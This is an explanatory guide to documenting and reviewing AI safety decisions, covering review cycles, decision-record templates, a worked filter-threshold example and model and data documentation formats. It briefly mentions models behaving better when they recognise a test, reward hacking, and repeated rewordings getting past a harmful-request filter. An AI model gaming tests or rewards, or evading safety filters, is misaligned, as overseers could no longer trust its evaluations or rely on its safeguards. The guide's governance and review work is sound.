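# Documentation for asynchronous, cross-disciplinary review of AI safety decisions

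## What asynchronous review of AI safety decisions is

In asynchronous review, people read a document and comment on it at different times, without a meeting. AI companies and the outside experts who check their work use it for safety decisions, such as whether to release a model, which customers can use it, and how strict to make the filter that blocks dangerous requests. These decisions draw on several fields, so a sound check needs cross-disciplinary reviewers, people whose training differs from the author's. These reviewers rarely work in the same office or have the same schedule.

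Suppose a team must decide by the end of the month whether to release a new model. In testing, the model was good at finding security holes in software, and some test users in distress began to confide in it. Four people outside the team should check the decision: a lawyer, a security engineer, a clinician and a social scientist. The lawyer works nine time zones away. The clinician sees patients most weekdays, the security engineer is on call, and the social scientist has a university post and is free only two days a month. They can't find an hour when all four are free, and an hour would be too short anyway. So the team writes down what it knows and what it proposes to do, and the four read it when they can.

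Real cases are similar. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its account of one. Tests had shown that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, a skill useful to both defenders and attackers. The company gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. By late November the question applied to a whole class of models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

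*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a synthesis of research on the subject, calls people who write documentation producers and people who read and use it consumers. One team can be both. For example, a compliance team reads the engineers' account of a system to see whether it meets the rules, then writes its own document telling the engineers what limits apply. In a review, people switch roles constantly, since anyone who leaves a comment has produced something that the document's author must read.

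### The review cycle

The steps in the cycle are drafting, circulation, reading, comments, replies, revision, decision and archiving. Software companies have used most of these steps for years to review engineering designs, and much of the published detail comes from those companies.

The draft includes test results, the options and a deadline. It should be complete enough for someone unfamiliar with the work to disagree with it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, the same subject matter experts assess the risks and draft the report on them. These experts know the most about the risks, but they are also the least likely to notice what they have left out.

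To circulate a draft, the author asks named people to review it by a set date. Microsoft's *Async Design Reviews*, a guide for software teams, makes the author responsible for finding reviewers and advises asking each of them directly before assigning the work, because a draft that nobody has agreed to read tends to go unread. The author should also mark unfinished work as unfinished, since people comment differently on a sketch and on a final proposal. Ziftci and Greenberg found in *Improving Design Reviews at Google* that some authors there add approvers in waves, beginning with close colleagues. This keeps the early discussion manageable, but in a cross-disciplinary review the clinician and the social scientist would join last, when the author is least willing to start again.

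Meetings cut short the reading step more than any other. Each reviewer reads the document using what they know from their own field and ends up with a list of doubts. Microsoft counts extra thinking time and broader participation among the main benefits of the method.

Reviewers record those doubts in the comments as issues. Each issue is one objection or question with a pointer to the passage it concerns, and someone tracks it until it is closed. Anthropic asks internal reviewers of its risk reports to look for weaknesses in the methods, gaps in the analysis, and places that need more evidence or a clearer explanation.

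The author then replies to each issue with a change, an answer, or a refusal with reasons. Microsoft sets a limit of two rounds of question and response, after which the people involved should talk in person or on a call. Asynchronous review therefore includes live conversation, but reserves it for points that writing has failed to settle. Someone then has to record the outcome in the document, or the reviewers who missed the call won't learn of it.

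During revision, the author uses the replies to write a new version. Ziftci and Greenberg describe fluid reviews at Google, where authors may keep editing after some approvers have signed off, and comments may still be open when the last approval arrives. That may be tolerable for an internal software design, but it works badly for a release decision. A lawyer's approval of Tuesday's text doesn't cover changes made by Friday, and an open comment may raise an important problem. Each sign-off needs to name the version it covers.

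In the decision step, a named person makes a choice based on the revised document and its remaining disagreements. Anthropic sends the risk report, the internal feedback and any external feedback it has received to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide, then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the added risk small, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Sending the internal feedback with the report lets directors see what the company's own experts disputed, which the final version alone would not show them.

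The last step is to archive the final version, the comments, the replies and the decision so that a later reader can reopen the record. According to an article on design critique in A List Apart, a magazine for web designers, many design tools make conversations disappear once somebody resolves them and always show the latest version. The article proposes explicit checkpoints instead. Safety decisions especially need such a record because evidence keeps arriving after the decision. Before letting staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. To judge whether the first review was careless or just took place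 before the relevant evidence existed, a reader needs to see what the reviewers had at the time.

At Google, Ziftci and Greenberg studied 141,652 approved design documents, whose authors and approvers worked across 20 time zones. The median time from a document's creation to its last approval was 722 hours, or about thirty days, with an average of only 2.6 approvers. That time includes writing the document and any weeks when the project stood idle, so the review itself took less. Still, a month is a long time to hold up a finished model. It is much better suited to reviewing a scheduled report. Anthropic, for example, publishes its risk reports every three to six months and asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving one.

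### Questions that a meeting would settle aloud

In a meeting, a lawyer can ask what "low risk" means and get an answer in ten seconds. In writing, the answer may take a day if the two people live far apart, and a busy reviewer may simply guess. The guess then goes unnoticed because the author can't see that the reviewer is confused. So the author has to answer in advance the questions people would have asked in a meeting: what the terms mean, which options the team rejected, how sure the team is of each result, and what it wants from each reader.

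Writing about companies that build on another developer's model, Winecoff and Bogen point out that detailed accounts of how a model was tested matter most to people who cannot consult its developers. External reviewers can be in the same position. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report.

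Anticipating reviewers' questions helps them more than writing more does. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August 2026 report for its candour and called many of its disclosures new. But the report was 186 pages long, thezvi found it "a rough one to fully get through", and several of its supporting claims remained hard for an outsider to evaluate. A clinician with a free half-hour between patients will have more trouble than thezvi, a willing reader with years of practice on such documents.

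### Description, decision and argument

People often use "documentation" for three different things. A description covers what a system is and how it behaved in tests. A decision record states one choice, along with the options, the evidence, the expected consequences and the reasons for choosing one option over the others. An argument gives reasons to believe the choice is safe, in steps that a reader can challenge one at a time.

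Mythos Preview shows how much the description of a model, the argument about its risks and the decision about its release can differ. The description included the model's striking skill at breaking into software. The argument concerned catastrophic risk, which Anthropic concluded remained low. It believed the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic still decided to withhold the model from general release because of what attackers might do with its hacking skill, and noted that its scaling policy had not required this. Somebody who read only the argument would have predicted general release, while the description alone could have supported either decision.

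Descriptions, decision records and arguments also fail in different ways, so a reviewer needs to know which one they are checking. A description fails when a test measured the wrong thing. A decision record fails when it omits the best option. An argument can fail even when all its facts are true, because the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Anthropic made clear which kind of document it was writing when it piloted its first risk report in 2025. It chose the name "risk report" over "affirmative case", the term in its policy at the time, because it was not yet arguing that it had achieved a particular level of risk set in advance.

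The usual document types mix the three in different proportions. A model card is a short, structured document on a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits, so it is nearly all description. A system card is a developer's longer report on a released AI system's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, usually with some argument. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview was its first for a model that it did not make generally available. A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a risk report, a company assesses the severe risks its models pose and how well it has contained them. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its publicly deployed models together, while a system card covers one.

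Companies' published documents are most likely to lack a record of the decision itself. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined cards and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether a reader could trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and that claim to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where one of these connections is missing, the public has a summary of the company's judgement but little means of tracing how the company reached it.

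### Documentation and transparency

Winecoff and Bogen warn that people confuse keeping a record with publishing it. They note that a company may hold complete documentation that interested outsiders never see, and that what it does publish may omit the most relevant details even though its staff wrote them down.

Anthropic produces its risk reports in several versions. At least 200 employees receive the full final text, the rest of its regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions, and the public receives a third version. The company may redact text to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or personal privacy, or to avoid helping someone do harm. It commits to acknowledging each redaction in the public version and trying to give a brief reason for it. For the Mythos Preview risk report, Anthropic also asked people inside and outside the company who could see the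 full text to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

This affects how far readers can rely on a review. An outsider who finds a gap in the public version often cannot tell whether the analysis is missing or was withheld, while a reviewer with the full text can. But a company can publish hundreds of pages and still keep no usable record of why it made its decision, and then its own staff can review it little better than the public can.

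### Who reviews, and what they ask

Winecoff and Bogen list engineers, designers, product managers, compliance staff and the executives who approve a launch among the readers of documentation inside a company. A release decision also involves specialists from outside the company. Each reader tends to have a question typical of their role.

| Reviewer | A typical question about a release |
|---|---|
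| Lawyer | Which legal duties does this release trigger, and can we keep every promise the text makes? |
| Security engineer | What could an attacker do with this model, and what would stop them? |
| Clinician | What happens to a patient or a person in crisis who acts on a wrong answer? |
| Social scientist | Do the people in the tests resemble the people who will use the model? |
| Evaluation researcher | Could the model have recognised the test and behaved better because of it? |
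| Compliance officer | Who approved this, under which rule, and where is the evidence? |
| Product manager | Which uses does the decision rule out, and how will customers find out? |
| Executive | Which load-bearing claim, one whose failure would overturn the conclusion, is the weakest? |

Reviewers need standing for their questions to have much effect. Guidance from the US standards institute NIST, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-4.1*, recommends "effective challenge", in which experts question important design decisions and have the authority and stature to change them. This is partly to guard against groupthink. The guidance also recommends involving legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of the design process. For external reviewers, Anthropic looks for people who know how safety tests can mislead, who have no financial interest in the company, and whose income and reputation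 do not depend entirely on pleasing it or similar firms. The social scientist with two free days a month may meet the last two conditions more easily than any employee, but may need the most help from the document to understand how safety tests can mislead.

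## What the record of a single decision should contain

Software engineers have the most practice at documenting individual decisions. They use architecture decision records, short text files that each cover one design choice, such as which database to use. Michael Nygard's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a Cognitect blog post, set out the format. Nygard worried that newcomers who don't know the reasons for a puzzling past decision can only accept or change it blindly. They may keep a decision that no longer suits the circumstances, or undo one that protects something nobody has tested yet. An engineer who inherits an oddly strict safety filter has the same problem.

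### The architecture decision record

Nygard's format has five parts: title, context, decision, status and consequences. The context describes the facts and competing pressures in neutral language. The decision states the team's response in full sentences that begin "We will". The status is "proposed" until the people concerned agree, and then "accepted". The consequences cover bad effects as well as good ones. The record is one or two pages long. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old record, marks it "superseded" and links it to the new one.

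The format has no section for rejected options. Markdown Architectural Decision Records (MADR) adds one. (Markdown is a simple way of formatting plain text.) MADR's maintainers think any important decision should have a structured record, and for a time they had the "A" stand for "Any" (*Markdown Any Decision Records*). *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (ZIO, 2022) goes through the template field by field. After the problem come the decision drivers, which are the qualities and constraints that matter, and then the options considered. The writer names the chosen option, gives the reason in a sentence with "because", and lists good and bad consequences. Optional fields cover who decided, whom they consulted, whom they informed, and how someone will confirm that the team carried out the decision. A last optional section covers assumptions, the team's confidence and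 when to revisit the choice.

ZIO warns against pseudo-alternatives, which are listed options that aren't real candidates. In a safety decision, the usual pseudo-alternative is "no filter at all", which makes any filter look good by comparison.

A real record can be very short. *Use Markdown Architectural Decision Records*, written by the developers of JabRef, a program for managing references, lists the options they considered for their record format, which were MADR, Nygard's format, two others and no format at all. They chose MADR, and their first reason was that "Implicit assumptions should be made explicit."

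In *One Size Fits All?*, Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026) asked 33 software engineering students to write one record in Nygard's short format and one in the longer MADR template, a week apart. Nygard's format had the higher median score, about 0.8 against 0.7 for MADR. But half of the score depended on how fast the students wrote, how rarely they looked at the guidance and how objective they found the template, and another 35% on whether they would recommend it. Comprehension counted for only 15%, and was measured only by whether students could find the sections for context, decision and consequences. Several students said that MADR explained the reasons for a decision better. The experiment is decent evidence that the short format is easier to write, but little evidence about which format serves reviewers better, since nobody from another field had to read the records.

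Current advice is to keep the record short and add some of the missing content. Fowler's *Architecture Decision Record* (2026) recommends a single page that puts the most important material first and includes the serious alternatives with their pros and cons, the level of confidence in the decision, and any change that should make the team reconsider it. Fowler also notes that engineers usually store these records next to the code, which some find makes them too hard for non-developers to use. A reviewer without an account on the code repository, such as a lawyer, needs a link to an ordinary web page.

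### The AI decision record in RAD-AI

A trained model is less predictable than a database because it depends on its data and can get worse when the world changes. *RAD-AI* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) therefore adds seven fields to MADR: model alternatives, dataset, fairness and bias, model lifetime, retraining trigger, explainability, and regulatory status.

Their example is an invented service that plans routes for public transport. The team chooses a method based on decision trees over a neural network because a public service has to be able to explain its predictions. The dataset field lists 18 months of data and 2.1 million trips. Under fairness, the team commits to monitoring under-served districts and keeping the gap in prediction quality between districts to no more than 15%. It expects the model to last about twelve months, and will retrain it sooner if the average error exceeds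 5.5 minutes for three days running. A social scientist could use this record to ask why the team tolerates a gap of 15%, or whether districts are the right unit when the people who wait longest may be night workers in every district.

Larsen and Moghaddam evaluated the whole RAD-AI framework, and the decision record is one of its eleven parts. Six software-architecture practitioners rated how well different templates covered ten categories of information, drawn from the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They scored each category 0 if the template had no place for it, 1 for partial coverage and 2 for a dedicated section. The standard version of arc42, a widely used template for describing software, averaged 7.3 out of 20, and with the RAD-AI additions it averaged 18.5. Larsen and Moghaddam also tried to document the machine-learning platforms of Uber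 and Netflix from public sources. For each company, the standard templates covered two of ten AI-specific concerns partly and none fully, while RAD-AI covered eight fully and two partly. Fairness was only partly covered at both companies.

These results show that RAD-AI has headings for things that older templates leave out. A rating of 2 doesn't mean that anyone would fill in the section well, or that a reader would learn anything from it. The same gap analysis shaped both the additions and the tests, a circularity Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge. The AI decision record was the main contribution to only one category, training methods, which was also the only one that the extended arc42 still covered partially. The framework was designed for conventional machine learning, and extending it to language models is future work. The seven fields are a sensible checklist, but nobody has yet tested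 whether they help a reviewer find a mistake.

### What a reviewer from another discipline needs

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes testing whether a field is essential by removing its answer from a complete record. The test is whether a reader who has only the remaining record and the items it cites can still explain the decision, tell how far it reaches, work through it again, and challenge it. If not, the answer was necessary. Brandes arrives at ten questions this way, including who decided, under what rule, why the matter was unsettled, and what the decision does not establish.

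Brandes had institutional rulings in mind, such as the release of an image for a campaign. The record of a safety decision under review by several disciplines needs much the same content, plus a question for each reviewer. The table shows how much of this content the engineering formats provide.

| What the reviewer needs | Nygard's format | MADR | Added by the AI decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
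| The question being decided | Context | Context and problem statement | Nothing |
| Rejected options | No section | Considered options | Model alternatives |
| Assumptions | No section | Optional | Nothing |
| Evidence and its uncertainty | No section | Optional | Dataset |
| Who could be harmed | Consequences, in general | Consequences, in general | Fairness and bias |
| Dissent | No section | Optional note on team agreement | Nothing |
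| The owner | No section | Optional list of deciders | Nothing |
| What would reopen the decision | No section | Optional | Model lifetime, retraining trigger |
| The question for each reviewer | No section | No section | Nothing |

The wording of the question affects who feels able to answer it. "Which threshold performs best?" sounds like a question for engineers. "How many harmless requests should we block to stop one more harmful one?" describes the same decision, but a clinician or a lawyer can see that it involves a value judgement. The list of rejected options also helps people from other fields, who may know of an option the team never thought of but can only notice that it's missing if they have the list.

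Assumptions are often about the outside world, where the reviewer may know more than the author. An engineer might assume that a user whose request is blocked will look elsewhere, and a clinician may know that some won't. Evidence should come with its source, sample size and a range, but these are often missing. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reviewed online companies' risk assessments in 2025 and found missing evidence and little explanation of how companies had concluded that their safety measures worked, according to the trade association techUK.

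The author should name the people who could be harmed if the team acts and the people who could be harmed if it doesn't, because these are usually different people. "Users" is too broad to be much use. The record should also include any dissent, with the dissenters' own reasons. Later readers can use it to judge how firmly to rely on the decision, as Brandes points out, and a reviewer with only half an hour can use it to decide where to look first.

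The record should name the decision's owner, the person who can change the decision and has to answer objections to it. Ofcom's guidance calls for naming the person responsible for a risk assessment, but the law firm Slaughter and May reported that 69 of the 104 assessments in the review did not. A reviewer who objected to one of those 69 would not know whom to persuade.

The record should name an observable event that would reopen the decision, and a date for reviewing it if that event never happens. "We will monitor performance" provides neither. Brandes asks for the conditions that must stay true for a decision to hold, such as a licence remaining in force, so that a reader can tell when the decision has lapsed even if nobody has withdrawn it.

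The last field is a specific question for each reviewer. The engineering formats lack one, probably because they were designed for readers who share the author's training and know what to look for. A lawyer who receives a page about filter thresholds with the message "any comments?" may reasonably have none. The question should be only a starting point, because reviewers who answer nothing else will miss any issue the author overlooked.

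### Why the reasons have to be written at the time

According to the arc42 documentation, developers can usually see a decision in the source code but not the motivation behind it. Busy teams often plan to write down their reasons later, using the code as a reminder, but the settings file for a safety filter might contain a threshold of 0.62 and nothing else.

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, measured how much of the reasoning behind code changes survives in written records. For 63 changes from five open-source projects, they read the linked material, including problem reports, reviews, comments and the messages that developers attach to changes. They found the goal of the change in 61 cases, the need for it in 34, rejected alternatives in 9, side effects in 2, and constraints in none. The work took about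 83 hours. A cross-disciplinary reviewer most needs the alternatives, side effects and constraints, which were missing most often. Some reasons may have survived in emails and chats, which the study left out, but an outside reviewer can rarely search those.

An AI model may not be able to reconstruct the reasons for a decision from code, because the code doesn't include reasons people gave only on a call. Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, gave four language models the code changes behind 30 documented decisions. One of the researchers read the output of the best model, Gemini 3 Pro. The model usually described the changes well but often left out the reasons. Showing it examples of good records made its answers shorter but didn't help it include them. Stronger models exist now, but Karan and colleagues expect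 the problem to persist because it comes from the input.

A model can guess, however, and its guesses may be convincing. Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis (2026), in *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code*, gave a small model the problem statements from ten real decision records in a Microsoft project. A larger model rated four of the resulting decisions as matching the real ones and the other six as different but justifiable. In eight cases, the alternatives the small model listed diverged from those the developers had considered, and in the other two they overlapped only partly. A reviewer who received such a record would see a sensible decision and sensible rejected options, but could not tell that the team had never discussed those options.

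People also rationalise their decisions afterwards, often without meaning to. Brandes argues that a record written after a decision may be accurate, but that a reader can't tell it apart from a rationalisation. American courts address this problem by judging a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. Brandes suggests an automatic check that flags any record made more than 24 hours after its decision. But dates can be false, and a false record can pass every automatic check, so a reviewer who doubts a record has to look at the cited evidence or at a second record that the decision-maker doesn't control.

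Asynchronous review helps here, provided it happens before the decision. Reviewers need to read the reasons while the status is still "proposed", so the team has to write them down by then, and the dated draft shows what the team thought at the time. Fowler also sees a benefit in writing important documents, because it often brings out differences of opinion that the group then has to discuss.

### A worked example: where to set a filter

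Suppose an AI assistant has a filter for harmful requests, meaning those from people who want to poison someone. The filter scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. The assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 500 are harmful. The team is choosing between a strict threshold, A, and a looser one, B.

| Per day | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 85% |
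| Harmful requests caught | 475 | 425 |
| Harmful requests missed | 25 | 75 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 2% | 0.3% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,990 | about 2,999 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 2.3% | 12.4% |

Recall is the share of harmful requests caught, and precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful. Precision is low at both thresholds because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to one. The team prefers threshold B. Here is a weak record of that choice.

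> Title: Filter threshold
>
> Status: Accepted
>
> Context: We need to protect people from harmful content while keeping the assistant useful.
>
> Decision: We tested several thresholds and chose B, which gives the best balance of safety and user experience.
>
> Consequences: The filter catches 85% of harmful requests, with a false-positive rate of only 0.3%. We will continue to monitor performance.

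The record has all five of Nygard's headings, and every sentence in it may be true. The clinician can ask what kinds of harmless requests the filter blocks, but might not, because 0.3% looks tiny and the record omits the daily traffic, which would show that 0.3% is 3,000 requests a day. The lawyer can object that nobody has taken responsibility for the decision, and that no one can judge whether the blocking is proportionate without seeing the other options. The security engineer can ask who wrote the harmful requests in the test, and what monitoring result would make the team change its mind. These objections are fair, but they are all requests for information. Under Microsoft's limit of two rounds of written questions, the reviewers would use up the first round on them before anyone discussed the threshold.

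A good record is longer, though it still fits on about two pages.

> Title: Block requests about poisoning at threshold B
>
> Status: Proposed. Version 3, 9 March. Decision due 23 March.
>
> Owner: Tom Pryce, head of safeguards, makes the decision and answers comments.
>
> Question: How many harmless requests about poisons should we block to stop one more harmful one?
>
> Decision: We will block at B. Moving to A would stop 50 more harmful requests a day but block about 17,000 more harmless ones, or 340 for each harmful one. We think that is too many, because some people who ask about poisons are in an emergency.
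>
> Rejected options: (1) Threshold A, for the reason above. (2) Block at B, and have staff read everything that scores between A and B. At two minutes each, reading those 17,000 or so requests a day would take 71 people working eight-hour shifts.
>
> Evidence: We found 20 harmful requests in a random sample of 40,000, which suggests 500 in a million. The true number could be about 300 to 770. We measured the catch rates on 400 harmful requests that our own staff wrote. The true rate on requests like these could be 81% to 88% for B and 92% to 97% for A.
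>
> Assumptions: The model itself refuses most of the harmful requests that the filter misses. We have not measured this. We also assume that people we block by mistake will call the poison centre whose number we show them.
>
> Who could be harmed: Victims of people whose requests get through (75 requests a day at B), and people who need urgent advice. We read 200 harmless requests that B blocked, and 31 were about a possible poisoning in progress, which suggests about 465 a day.
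>
> Dissent: Two of our six engineers prefer A. They argue that someone we block by mistake can ask elsewhere, while nobody can undo a poisoning.
>
> Limits: We tested English text only. This decision does not cover images or other languages.
>
> Reopen if: A monthly sample of 40,000 contains 40 or more harmful requests, or someone publishes a way around the filter. Otherwise we will review the decision on 1 September.
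>
> Questions for reviewers: Clinician: what happens to someone with a possible poisoning who sees our message? Lawyer: what must we tell people we block, and do they need a way to appeal? Security engineer: how many rewordings would it take to get past B?

The clinician can now start with the 31 emergencies. If emergencies made up the same share of blocked requests at A, the filter would turn away about 3,100 of them a day, compared with 465 at B, so the clinician may agree that B is better. But 465 is still a lot of frightened people to send to a phone number, particularly in countries without a poison centre. The clinician can propose that the assistant give first-aid advice in emergencies, and can challenge the dissenters' claim that people can ask elsewhere, because minutes matter in some poisonings.

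The lawyer can point out that about seven in eight of the requests blocked at B are harmless. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, an article about similar tools published by a society for technology lawyers, argues that it doesn't take many false positives to interfere disproportionately with freedom of expression. In Britain, the *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* say that certain tools for detecting intimate images shared without consent should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Ofcom's draft guidance on the same kind of tool says that more human review is likely to be appropriate when a company sets it to favour recall. Neither text applies to a poison filter, but they might prompt the lawyer to look again at the second rejected option. The team worked out how much work it would take to read 17,000 requests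 that score between the thresholds, but not the 3,424 that B blocks. Reading those at two minutes each would take about 14 people and could free most of the harmless ones.

The security engineer objects that 85% is the catch rate for a single request, and a determined poisoner will try again. If each rewording had a separate 15% chance of getting past B, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for A. Real attempts aren't independent, so these numbers are only rough evidence that the record understates A's advantage against the most dangerous users. The engineer can suggest restricting accounts after several blocked requests. They can also point out that the decision depends on an unmeasured assumption, that the model refuses most of what the filter misses. In the test, B missed 60 of the 400 harmful requests. The team can send those 60 to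 the model and count the refusals well before 23 March.

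## Templates proposed for documenting data, models and systems

A decision record can stay at two pages only if other documents describe the data, the model and the product around it. Researchers have proposed templates for those descriptions since 2018, and Winecoff and Bogen collected 37 frameworks for their synthesis. Most of the templates' designers wanted to tell outsiders what a team had built. Someone reviewing a safety decision also needs to know what the team chose and why, so each template is worth searching for questions that begin with "why".

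The information these templates record is hard to recover later. Winecoff and Bogen point out that nobody can tell from a finished model how people labelled its data or which legal and ethical reviews took place. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose ABOUT ML project gathers advice on documentation, treats documentation as a process as well as a document, because filling in a template can make a team reconsider its work even if few people read the result.

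### Templates for data

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which document the collections of text and speech that language researchers use. The first field, the curation rationale, explains which texts the team chose and why. Other fields cover the variety of language, the speakers, the people who labelled the data, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) reports that Bender and Friedman wanted a data statement in most writing about language technology, including the documentation of finished systems. A social scientist could learn from a data statement that everybody who labelled a set of insults came from the same country. But data statements don't describe how a model behaves. Bender and Friedman have since revised the format, but it still covers only language data.

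*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposes a set of questions for documenting datasets of every kind. The idea comes from electronics, where each component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. The questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues wrote for people who create or use datasets, but thought that policymakers and people whose data is included might benefit too.

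Many of the questions ask for reasons. Creators should explain why a sample doesn't represent the whole, if it doesn't, and why they recommend a particular split between training and testing data, if they do. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They want creators to read every question before collecting data, while they can still change their plans, and they oppose automating the process for the same reason.

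A datasheet would have helped the reviewers of the poison filter. It has questions about who collected the data and how, so the team would have had to explain that its own staff wrote the 400 harmful test requests. But it has no question about the options the team rejected, such as asking outside toxicologists to write the requests. Gebru and colleagues also warn that a datasheet doesn't verify what a dataset contains. Their two example datasheets, for a set of face photographs and a set of film reviews, are easy cases because they picked datasets that already had exemplary documentation.

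Datasheets are still a standard reference for documenting data. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared five documentation formats and credited datasheets with making it more transparent where data came from, how it was collected and whether people consented. They also found that datasheets give limited help in tracking versions, which matters to anyone who has to check an approval against the data as it was at the time.

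Mahima Pushkarna, Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson of Google proposed Data Cards in 2022 for readers with very different levels of expertise. Data Cards sort questions into "telescopes", which give an overview, "periscopes", which add technical detail, and "microscopes", which cover the human decisions, assumptions and policies behind a dataset. A reviewer from another field can start with the telescopes and look for reasons in the microscopes. Like datasheets, Data Cards don't cover the model's behaviour, which has to be documented separately.

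Other researchers have built Data Cards into larger schemes. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), a proposal for meeting EU rules, pairs a model card with a data card and moves all information about data from the model card to the data card. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sets out what developers should publish with an open model. It recommends that a data card cover the dataset's motivation, collection process and intended uses, but it firmly requires only that the card have an open licence, so on a strict reading a nearly empty card could meet the requirement.

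### Templates for models and services

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every released model come with a one- to two-page record, called a model card. Its nine sections cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, factors, metrics, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might change how well the model works, such as a person's age or skin type, the camera, or the lighting. The card should give results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors, because a model might do well on women overall and on older people overall but badly on older women.

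"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template for many readers, including developers, companies deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model who might use its card to seek a remedy. In response to several of the prompts, the team explains why it chose its performance measures over others, why it chose its threshold and test datasets, and why it hasn't tested any factor it knows to be important.

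All of those questions concern how the team measured the model. Mitchell and colleagues intend the card for a model that has already passed a careful review, in which someone concluded that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the risks. The most important safety decision therefore precedes the card, and none of the nine sections covers it. The ethical considerations section comes closest, with prompts about risks, likely victims and mitigations, and room to describe any review by an outside board.

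Model cards have become much more common than the other early templates. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) calls them an industry norm and notes that most of the more than two million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have some form of documentation. Quality varies, and Yang and colleagues cite audits that found many projects had left important sections blank. Mitchell and colleagues had warned that a card is only as reliable as the people who fill it in, and recommended outside audits as well.

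Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed FactSheets, which document the service a customer uses rather than the model inside it. They had noticed that one service may combine several models, and that safe components can add up to an unsafe system. Data scientists also usually build these services while ordinary software developers buy them, so the buyer may not know what to ask. FactSheets follow the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document used in industries such as telecommunications to give evidence that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data, models and tests).

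FactSheets are better than model cards at preserving history. A supplier can add test results but can't remove old ones, and any change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet. An auditor should be able to tell from the lineage which version was running on a given day, how often the supplier had retrained it, and what triggered the retraining. This would help a reviewer find out what a team knew when it approved a release.

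The questions draw out fewer reasons, however. Several of them could be answered with one word, such as whether the supplier checked the service against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool it). Suppliers also run the tests themselves, and Arnold and colleagues worried that suppliers would choose flattering conditions unless the industry agreed on standard ones. IBM has since built FactSheets into its commercial governance software. Adoption elsewhere is uneven, according to Yang and colleagues, partly because FactSheets require more resources to write and maintain.

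Reward reports come closest to recording decisions. They document reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, discusses four design choices and links each to a risk. The choices are how far ahead the system looks, what it gets rewarded for, what information it can use, and whether several agents train together. The choice of reward, for instance, carries the risk of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want. The template covers what the system optimises and why, whom it affects, and how the team built it, tested it and will maintain it. The team updates the report whenever the system or its assumptions change.

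Suppose a video app rewards its recommendation system for minutes watched. A model card would give the system's accuracy. A reward report would give the team's reasons for choosing minutes over an alternative such as viewers' ratings, and a clinician who treats sleep-deprived teenagers could dispute those reasons. Reward reports contain less information about training data, and they suit systems that keep learning after release better than models that stay fixed. They also seem to be little used. Yang and colleagues leave them out of their comparison, even though reinforcement learning is now a routine part of training chatbots.

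By 2024 there were so many templates that some of the people who had created them tried to identify what good documentation has in common. Kasia Chmielinski, Sarah Newman and colleagues, including people who had worked on datasheets, model cards and FactSheets, proposed the CLeAR framework. Under it, documentation should be comparable (readers can compare documents), legible (they can understand them), actionable (they can use them) and robust (somebody keeps them up to date). The framework gives practitioners and policymakers principles and trade-offs to consider, rather than a form to fill in. A company can use it to choose or adapt a template, but it has no field to prompt an author who has forgotten to give reasons.

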